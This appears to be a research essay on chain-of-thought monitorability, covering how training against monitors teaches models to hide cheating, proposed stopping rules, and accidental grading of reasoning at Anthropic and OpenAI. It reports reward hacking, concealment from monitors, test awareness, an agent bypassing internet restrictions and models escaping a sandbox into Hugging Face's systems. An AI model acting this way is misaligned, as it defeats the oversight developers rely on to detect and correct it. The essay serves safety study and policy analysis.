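But a reward-seeking model isn't attached to particular rules, as Merton's officials were. Højmark and colleagues can detect reward-seeking because the model's behaviour changes when its belief about the grader does. If a new regulation reversed the old one, a reward-seeker would switch at once, whereas Merton's official would be troubled.

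Merton's official applies the rules even when nobody is checking, because his devotion to them has become part of his character. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may behave well only while it expects someone to grade it. In this respect it is closer to the officials Crozier described, who followed instructions because of what might happen to them if they didn't.

A model with a narrow habit is the better match for goal displacement. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking by pointing out that a model can learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without considering how its reward works. Such a model would probably keep skipping tests after the developer stopped rewarding it for doing so, at least until further training removed the habit. Its behaviour would then no longer serve any purpose, like that of the chickens in Merton's essay.

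The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A developer who corrects the reward can expect a reward-seeker to adjust as soon as it learns of the correction, except perhaps where it believes no grader is present. A model with a narrow habit needs further training to unlearn it, but tests are more likely to reveal the problem because the model has no reason to behave better during them.

### Pretraining, architecture and data from other models

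Some decisions that have nothing to do with cheating affect monitorability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined four influences at OpenAI: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. They used two proxies for monitorability. The first was how well a model performs without a chain of thought, because a model that can do a task without writing down its reasoning can also misbehave without writing it down. The second was CoT controllability, or how often a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when told to.

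Better pretraining improved how well models perform without a chain of thought. Researchers measure pretraining quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki, who wrote the post, expects further progress to weaken the main current methods of checking models for misalignment and to make models more aware of when they are in training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better performance without written reasoning.

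Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which passes the model's internal activity through some of the same layers repeatedly. This saves computation, but part of the reasoning never appears as text. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reported that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater capability rather than its architecture or direct pressure on its reasoning. The effects of capability and architecture are hard to separate in a single model, because a more efficient architecture can make a model more capable.

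The findings on controllability are less settled. Wang and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning and model-generated data "can increase" it, whereas OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that it fell with more training after pretraining. These findings could both be true, since "can increase" doesn't mean "always increases". Model-generated data is a plausible cause because a model that learns from another model's polished explanations might learn to produce reasoning in a requested style, but this is a conjecture.

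A model that can control its reasoning need not use that ability to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Wang and colleagues call both their proxies imperfect, but conclude from them that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

A ban on training against monitors would not stop this decline, because developers would still improve pretraining and architecture to make models more capable. The ban could still prevent an additional loss, as Google's comparison of two runs suggests. Its benefit depends on how quickly monitorability would decline without any pressure from monitors, and developers can learn that rate only by measuring monitorability in each new model.

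## Rules proposed for when to stop training against monitors

A stopping rule is a stated condition under which a developer will not start, or will end, training on a given oversight signal. It binds the developer only if someone can observe the condition and check that the developer acted on it. Researchers and companies have proposed bans, early stopping, regular measurement and public disclosure, but most of these proposals lack either a defined condition or a named party to check compliance.

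### Bans on grading the reasoning

The strictest rule is never to train against the monitor at all. After its 2025 experiment, OpenAI advised developers of frontier reasoning models not to apply strong supervision directly to chains of thought. It accepted that light supervision can help, but urged "extreme caution" because it is hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes a stricter policy for the company itself, an "ongoing commitment" to put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models.

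If a company doesn't train a model's reasoning to be presentable, that reasoning may break the company's content rules, so OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it before users see it.

The policy is also narrow because it covers only the written reasoning. A developer could comply with it while penalising a model for code that a judge flagged or for a probe's readings. Wong and colleagues tried both kinds of penalty, and both monitors became less reliable.

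In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a wider ban based on OpenAI's experiment. He distinguishes a model's output, the method the model used to produce it, and the technique a developer uses to analyse that method. Under his rule, developers may train only on the output, because they need the technique to detect misbehaviour. This rules out penalties based on probes as well as those based on reasoning. It would still allow Wong and colleagues' judge, which read only outputs.

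Mowshowitz also objects to indirect pressure, meaning any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or another one. He seems to have in mind a small budget for such pressure rather than a complete ban, since he calls the pressure that a technique can supply "precious" and tells developers to use it wisely. Nobody has measured how large that budget is. A complete ban would forbid staff to repair a training environment after a monitor had flagged a hack in it, and a monitor would be of little use if its findings could never influence a model.

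Both bans apply all the time, so neither needs a trigger, but checking them requires access to the training setup because outsiders cannot tell from a released model whether its reward included a monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI took a step towards outside checks by signing agreements with four independent assessors. As Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will work inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

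### Stopping while the penalty still helps

OpenAI's penalised agent improved before it learned to hide its cheating, which suggests stopping training before the hiding starts. Baker and colleagues think early stopping would work if developers had a general way to measure how much a model actually cheats.

Their own measure, which relied on undoing the agent's changes to the tests, worked because they knew which cheat to look for. But a developer who understands a loophole that well can usually close it or add the measure to the reward, and so doesn't need to train against a monitor. Monitors are most useful for loopholes that nobody has found yet, and no such measure exists for those.

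Human auditors could fill part of the gap, because deciding whether to stop training requires far fewer verdicts than computing rewards does. If auditors examine 300 unflagged attempts and find no cheats, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged attempts are cheats (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If they overlook half of all cheats at random, they need about 600 attempts for the same confidence. If they always overlook a certain kind of cheat, no sample size can rule out that kind. This limitation is serious for long programs, because OpenAI considers it impractical, and perhaps impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

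A developer could also insert tasks that can be passed only by cheating, like those in Guan and colleagues' tests, and stop training when the model begins to pass them without the monitor flagging it. This measures actual cheating, but only the kind that these tasks allow. It also fails if the model recognises the tasks as tests and behaves better on them.

### Measuring monitorability before deciding

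Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2025 that developers track monitorability instead of cheating. Developers would design good tests of monitorability, publish the results in each model's system card, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. Under the proposal, a developer that wants to use a new architecture whose reasoning a monitor cannot read should consider whether to proceed, and should explain its decision if it deploys the model.

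The most developed set of tests is the suite by Guan and colleagues, which contains three kinds:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and see whether the model's answers change. The monitor then has to detect the hint's influence. It is told that the hint was present even when it wasn't, so it must rely on what the model wrote.
- In process tests, a correct answer requires one of a few known steps, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of that step.
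- In outcome-property tests, researchers can establish some fact about the result independently, and the monitor has to predict it. The impossible programming tasks belong here.

Many of these tests involve no misbehaviour, which is useful because a well-behaved model provides few examples of cheating to test a monitor on. Guan and colleagues found some evidence that results on harmless tests correlate with results on harmful ones, though a future model might have reasons to conceal only the latter.

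Korbak and colleagues reasonably set no minimum score, because how accurate a monitor has to be depends on its use. A monitor with many false alarms may be acceptable if a developer can easily ask the model for another attempt, but one that usually works may be inadequate against a model that is trying to evade it. Their rule therefore has no fixed trigger, and each developer applies it to itself.

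### Disclosure to outsiders

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) proposes a standard list of what developers should report. Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring depends on five conditions, and they chose an indicator for each.

| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
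| People can read the reasoning | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning reflects the model's actual computation | Results of several tests of faithfulness, before and after the later stages of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor |
| The reasoning tells the monitor more than the actions do | Monitor's performance with actions only, reasoning only and both |

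They selected these indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate on qualities such as how informative it is and how easily an outsider could verify it. About ten other researchers commented on the scores, but nobody scored the candidates independently.

Davies and Bearman then examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported the last indicator and only partly reported the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported on each. That is optimistic, since partial reporting does not prove that full reporting is feasible, especially for architectural details that companies want to keep from competitors.

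Davies and Bearman left optimisation pressure on the reasoning out of their list of five indicators because outsiders often cannot verify it and developers regard their training setups as commercially sensitive. This is a large omission for a rule about training against monitors, since a company could report all five indicators without revealing whether it had trained against its monitor. Outsiders would see a fall in monitorability but might not learn its cause.

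The proposals also differ in what would set them off and who would check.

| Rule | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| No direct pressure on frontier models' reasoning | None, always in force | The developer, and since November 2026 partly outside assessors at OpenAI |
| Training on outputs only | None, always in force | Nobody named |
| Early stopping | True cheating begins to rise | The developer, if it has a measure |
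| Weighing monitorability in decisions | The developer's judgement | The developer, with results in system cards |
| Disclosure of five indicators | A model release or the end of a quarter | Qualified outsiders with access to raw reasoning |

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI's policy is the clearest of the three. The evidence that Anthropic has a similar policy is a 2025 comment by Jeffrey Ladish, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company had said it had one. The comment doesn't give the policy's wording or scope. Both companies have nonetheless graded some reasoning by accident.

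Google DeepMind has published monitorability measurements for its Gemini 4 Argon model but apparently has not publicly promised to keep reasoning out of the reward. Two of its researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, want developers to commit to transparent architectures or regulators to require them. They also want closer scrutiny of training practices that could make reasoning opaque. Davies and Bearman list these proposals among those made by other people, and the proposals do not bind the company.

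Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made more specific, though conditional, statements about access, but these do not limit what the companies may train on. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would "generally seek" to share information about architecture with outside evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment. Google DeepMind may give evaluators raw reasoning if that is proportionate to a specific purpose.

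### The monitorability tax and the case against a blanket ban

Baker and colleagues use "monitorability tax" to mean the performance a developer gives up by leaving the reasoning out of the reward. Guan and colleagues use it to mean the extra computation and slight loss of capability a developer accepts by replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller, more monitorable one that reasons at length.

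Whether this is worth paying for depends on how much damage an undetected incident would do. Suppose the larger model costs $1 per task and the smaller one $1.50. Both misbehave in one task out of 1,000, and the monitor's recall is 60% for the larger model and 90% for the smaller. The extra 50 cents then avoids 0.0003 undetected incidents per task, so it pays for itself only if an undetected incident costs more than about $1,700. An agent that controls a company's servers could easily cause that much damage, but one that drafts emails probably could not.

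Mowshowitz thinks it is in companies' own interest to accept a large tax, because customers can give more important work to a model they trust. He also expects them to accept too small a tax, since part of the benefit goes to everyone else. He quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted that executives would have to choose between readable reasoning and keeping up with competitors unless the main companies coordinated. A shared rule would reduce that pressure by imposing the same tax on everyone.

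But a ban could also reduce safety if training on the reasoning would make models better behaved. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible, "though far from clear", that some supervision of reasoning could substantially improve alignment. They warn that firm commitments to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out such methods, and say that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. Baker, the lead researcher on OpenAI's experiment, was one of the paper's senior authors, and so did not conclude that a permanent ban was the only sensible response.

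Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2026 for studying how to train against interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. Such research is compatible with a ban on using the methods in frontier models. Cundy and Gleave's work with a lie detector, for example, estimated roughly what share of lies a detector must catch before a small model becomes honest. A taboo that discouraged such experiments would leave developers with less evidence about when the ban is necessary. But a share that is enough for a small model may not be enough for a frontier model, and a developer who relied on it could make the monitor unreliable before noticing the difference.

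A ban can also create false confidence. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it is probably better not to optimise against chains of thought. But he worried that people were treating this as a complete solution, since a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of its chain of thought.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures CoT controllability with CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. It considered the low scores reassuring and promised to publish scores for future frontier models, to give early warning if models get better at shaping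 or hiding their reasoning.

The warning came in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two earlier models. These figures cover only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), because long reasoning is harder to control and an overall average would favour models that write less.

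Small improvements per sentence may explain why the score rose so fast. Suppose a chain of thought has 50 sentences and the model independently follows the instruction in each one with the same probability. Success rates of 92%, 96% and 99% per sentence then give overall scores of about 2%, 13% and 61%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows that steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. A stopping rule based on the overall score might therefore give little warning between one model and the next.

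Other developers have not reported a similar jump. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that controllability with the most effective prompt was slightly higher in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for length.

Controllability is only an ability, but OpenAI also found that monitorability had fallen. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned longer. Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage without being caught, a sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost none of it, though Astra sometimes kept the production system from giving an alert its highest priority.

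OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so a ban on such pressure would probably not have prevented either change.

The company released the model anyway, citing other tests that showed it was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra was also harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor's recall for Astra were less than half its recall for Sol (34 ÷ 73 ≈ 0.47). OpenAI did not report a drop of that size for this monitor, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

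Test awareness also complicates these results. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research tested Astra separately and found much higher rates of awareness. It concluded that seeing little misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

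As Korbak and colleagues had proposed, OpenAI measured monitorability, published the results and considered them before deployment. Outsiders could criticise the decision to deploy, but not for breaking the proposed rule. Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### No published number

No developer appears to have published a monitorability score at which it would halt training. OpenAI comes closest, stating in Astra's system card that it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It did not give the limit, and its wording would allow it to exceed the limit if it had such ways.

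On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman suggested a broader set of rules, with capability thresholds for the whole industry, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and for the first they would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to determine when a model reaches a threshold.

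They named no value for the threshold or the monitoring it would require. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that they did not specify who would enforce the limits. It reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

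A number would also be hard to choose for technical reasons. A monitorability score depends on the monitor, the tasks and the length of the reasoning, so a developer can improve it by changing any of these. Davies and Bearman avoided prescribing particular tests partly to make such gaming harder. A developer could instead promise that no model will score much lower than its predecessor on the same tests, but small losses would add up. Five successive drops of 10% would leave 59% of the original score.

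OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already sets thresholds that affect training, but they are for dangerous capabilities rather than monitorability. A model that reaches the "Critical" level requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. A threshold for monitorability could use the same arrangement, though the leaders who decide would also bear the commercial cost of stopping.

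### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026, neither time because of a monitorability score. Both pauses came after an incident in July in which models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

The first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI wrote in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It also introduced a stopping rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying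 activity, and if staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run.

An incident on 20 September tested that rule. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to have no live internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

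OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October without live internet access, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what improvements would justify restoring access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes a technical delay, but people may still hesitate to give the order.

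OpenAI also discarded the model involved in the September incident and repaired the network. The reward had already penalised what the model did, and the company could have continued training with a heavier penalty instead.

In July 2026, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In September, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and accurately describing what it had done, the Financial Express reports. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch, as cited by InfoCom, that the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. In August, it had argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour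 that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The September pause suggests a practical way to make monitorability a condition for training. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped when that assumption proved false. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Wang and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. If a safety case stated the lowest recall at which its argument still held, measuring a lower recall would invalidate the case, just as discovering that the model could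 reach the internet did.

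## How Anthropic and OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

A ban on grading a model's reasoning works only if the developer knows what its graders read. The record of a model's attempt at a task contains its reasoning as well as its actions and answer, so the developer has to keep the reasoning from the grader. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models before discovering that some graders had read the models' reasoning.

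### Unclear priorities for Claude Opus 4

In the earliest known case, Anthropic had no strict policy against applying training pressure to a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. It disclosed that training had put some pressure on the reasoning of Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and that this had probably discouraged both from revealing harmful information. Anthropic did not publish the details but shared some of them with METR, an independent evaluator.

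Anthropic discovered the problem when it tried to answer METR's questions and found that its staff had misunderstood one another about the subject. The company moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on models' reasoning in later assessments.

The pressure did not make Opus 4 good at concealment. In one test, Anthropic gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not keep the side task out of its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. Penalising reasoning probably has less effect on the reasoning a task requires than on what a model mentions without needing to.

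### Two errors in later Claude models

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still avoided training on the model's chain of thought. Two technical errors then broke this practice in Opus 4.6. The smaller one exposed reasoning to the reward in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this error and reported it in the Opus 4.6 system card.

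The larger error went unnoticed for longer. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, that reward code had been able to see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a reader's comment under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, it also affected the later models Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of episodes, and Opus 4.8, to a much smaller extent.

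A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily respond to it. For example, a program that checks whether a file exists gives the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. One commenter argued that the error could have had no effect, because a program can verify the results of the affected tasks. Others replied that a language model acting as grader might well mark down an attempt if its reasoning includes a plan to cheat.

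Anthropic's account supports the replies. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them. Anthropic accepts that this would have supervised the reasoning to some extent, but has not said how many episodes it involved. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which the reasoning could have changed the reward.

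Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model performed as well as before, so the reasoning did not depend on a private code. But this test cannot reveal omissions, because the paraphrase also lacks anything the original reasoning left out.

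Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, interpretability tools found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Showing that the grading error caused this would require comparing the model with a second version trained without the error.

The closest available comparison is between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to the same comment, the sharp drop in exposure between the two models made no significant difference to how often the model completed hidden side tasks undetected, or to its results on the process tests by Guan and colleagues. This suggests the exposure had little effect on what those tests measure, although the two models presumably differ in many other ways.

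### The charge of inadequate processes

Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the small error in Opus 4.6, at least enough to prevent the same mistake from recurring. Redwood speculated that many groups had been building training environments in parallel, that any of these environments could expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimated that noticing the larger error in the 4.6 models would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

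They considered the direct harm small because the affected models were not very dangerous, but they worried about later models. As developers hand more of their work to AI systems, people will check less of it, and the systems may overlook such mistakes or even cause them deliberately. A company that is wrong about what it trained on will also misjudge how far it can trust its safety tests.

The critics also thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors and did not take the incidents as typical of its safety work. They conceded that protecting the reasoning had not been a top priority, because Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning. However, Anthropic had changed its practice in 2025 so that it could rely on the reasoning more, which weakens this defence.

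Anthropic has apparently neither answered the criticism in public nor explained how it corrected the error. The much lower exposure in Opus 4.8 suggests that it corrected most of the error.

Anthropic repeated an error after noticing it once, which resembles what Crozier found in French agencies. But staff at those agencies saw the errors and lacked the power to correct them, while nobody at Anthropic seems to have seen the larger error.

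### OpenAI's scan of earlier training runs

The critics had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake in training several GPT-5 models. Language models called graders read the record of each attempt and gave a score that fed into the reward, and in some cases the record included the model's reasoning. OpenAI found these cases by building a system to detect them automatically and running it on past training runs.

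OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its post and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the evidence in detail. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (records of whole attempts).

OpenAI had two main reasons to think that monitorability had not clearly fallen:

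- Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A grader with access to the reasoning agreed with one without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
- The models' results on Guan and colleagues' measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected.

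It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. That would presumably have been the more informative test, because GPT-5.4 Thinking is the one designed to reason at length.

OpenAI ran separate experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one, it graded the reasoning in more samples than had been graded during any released model's training, and various properties of the reasoning still did not change.

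The reviewer judged that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added about deploying the affected models. The figure is a personal judgement, but the argument for it is reasonable. Until OpenAI investigated, it was possible that the graders had been reacting strongly to the reasoning, and the evidence rules that out.

### A penalty too rare to measure

The remaining concern is about pressure that is too weak or too rare for OpenAI's checks to pick up. In the reviewer's example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The share of all trajectories that lose reward in this way is

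1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or about one in 67,000. (The review misstates this product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large.) Over the course of training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goals but may keep them.

Neither of OpenAI's main checks would reveal this. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would hide an effect on 0.1% of scores. The monitorability score would not change either, because the model's reasoning on the tests would otherwise stay the same.

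Frontier training is so large that one trajectory in 67,000 could still amount to thousands of trajectories. OpenAI treats the amount of training as commercially sensitive, but the reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If a trajectory averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be a billion trajectories. The affected grader would then have scored 15 million of them and penalised 15,000 for mentioning the goals. For comparison, Wong and colleagues' judge became less reliable in runs of only about 100,000 attempts.

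How strongly a penalty affects training depends on the algorithm. Under the group formula given earlier, if 15 of 16 attempts tie and one scores slightly lower, the lower one's advantage is about −3.9. A larger penalty would give the same advantage, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the penalty. In practice, rewards also differ for other reasons, so a weak penalty has less effect than this.

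The reviewer assumed that the effect shrinks in proportion to the reasoning's share of the usual variation in reward. If that share is one ten-thousandth, training on N trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on N ÷ 10,000 trajectories in which only the reasoning affected the reward. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this assumption but thought that frontier developers probably know much more about it.

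The reviewer therefore thought it plausible that even the scaled-down amount of training exceeded the amount in almost all research on how quickly monitorability declines. This comparison used the misstated product, and the correct product makes the conclusion less certain.

OpenAI's separate experiments partly address the concern. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But grading might change rare properties, such as mentions of misaligned goals, much faster or more slowly, and the reviewer hoped OpenAI would test such properties.

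The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff also thought the power-seeking example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They or their monitors may have read enough trajectories to notice if one in a thousand mentioned such goals.

Even if the scenario were true, a monitor could probably still stop harmful actions, because the model's reasoning would reveal them when it tried to carry them out. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. That evidence would matter most when the developer was deciding how to train the next model.

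How convincing this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer thought the post looked very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing information is favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people. It would help if OpenAI also published the average difference between scores given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

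### Reasoning inherited from earlier models

Grading a model's reasoning by accident can affect later models even after developers correct the grader. Developers sometimes train a new model to reproduce text from an earlier one, including its reasoning. If the earlier model learned to leave certain things out of its reasoning, the new one may learn the same omissions even though no grader ever sees the new model's reasoning. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI trains some models on outputs from previous ones, and is moderately concerned that this will make problems hard to remove.

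Inheritance would also weaken the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 learned from the reasoning of more heavily affected models, similar test results could mean that both models had the same problem.

Filtering can have a similar effect. Anthropic disclosed that it selected some of Mythos Preview's training examples from earlier models' transcripts, using filters that had access to the reasoning. Suppose models cheat in 40 of 1,000 transcripts and admit it in their reasoning in half of those. A filter that removes every transcript with an admission would leave 980, including 20 with cheating that is never mentioned in the reasoning. The new model would then train on examples of cheating but none of admitting it. Anthropic has not said what its filters removed, so this shows only how such a filter could do harm.

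A reader of Redwood's review suggested that a later model could be affected even if the earlier model had no problem. Training on tidy examples might teach a model that its reasoning should look presentable, even if it would otherwise have learned to reason openly about misbehaviour. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice.

The reviewer warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading because of these other routes. Either inheritance or spillover from grading outputs could easily have affected monitorability more than the small share of training in which OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar guess about Anthropic. He thinks that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them, but that the accidents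 are not the main cause. He argues that Claude models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, so pressure on one affects the other.

The warning is persuasive for exposures as small as OpenAI's. It is a weaker argument against banning deliberate grading, where the grader might read the reasoning in every episode. Google's small comparison of two training runs suggests that such grading can make a model less likely to mention its reward hacks.

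### Checking what graders read

A developer can enforce a ban by reading random samples of exactly what its graders received. Redwood Research estimated that 100 samples would probably have revealed Anthropic's larger error if the reader knew what to look for. If graders saw the reasoning in a share p of episodes, the chance that n random samples include at least one of those episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

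| Exposed share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the small error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | about 30,000 |

A person could easily have found the first error and probably the second, but only an automated check was likely to find the third. Sampling also works poorly before a developer has trained its first model on a set of environments, because the developer may not yet have a representative sample.

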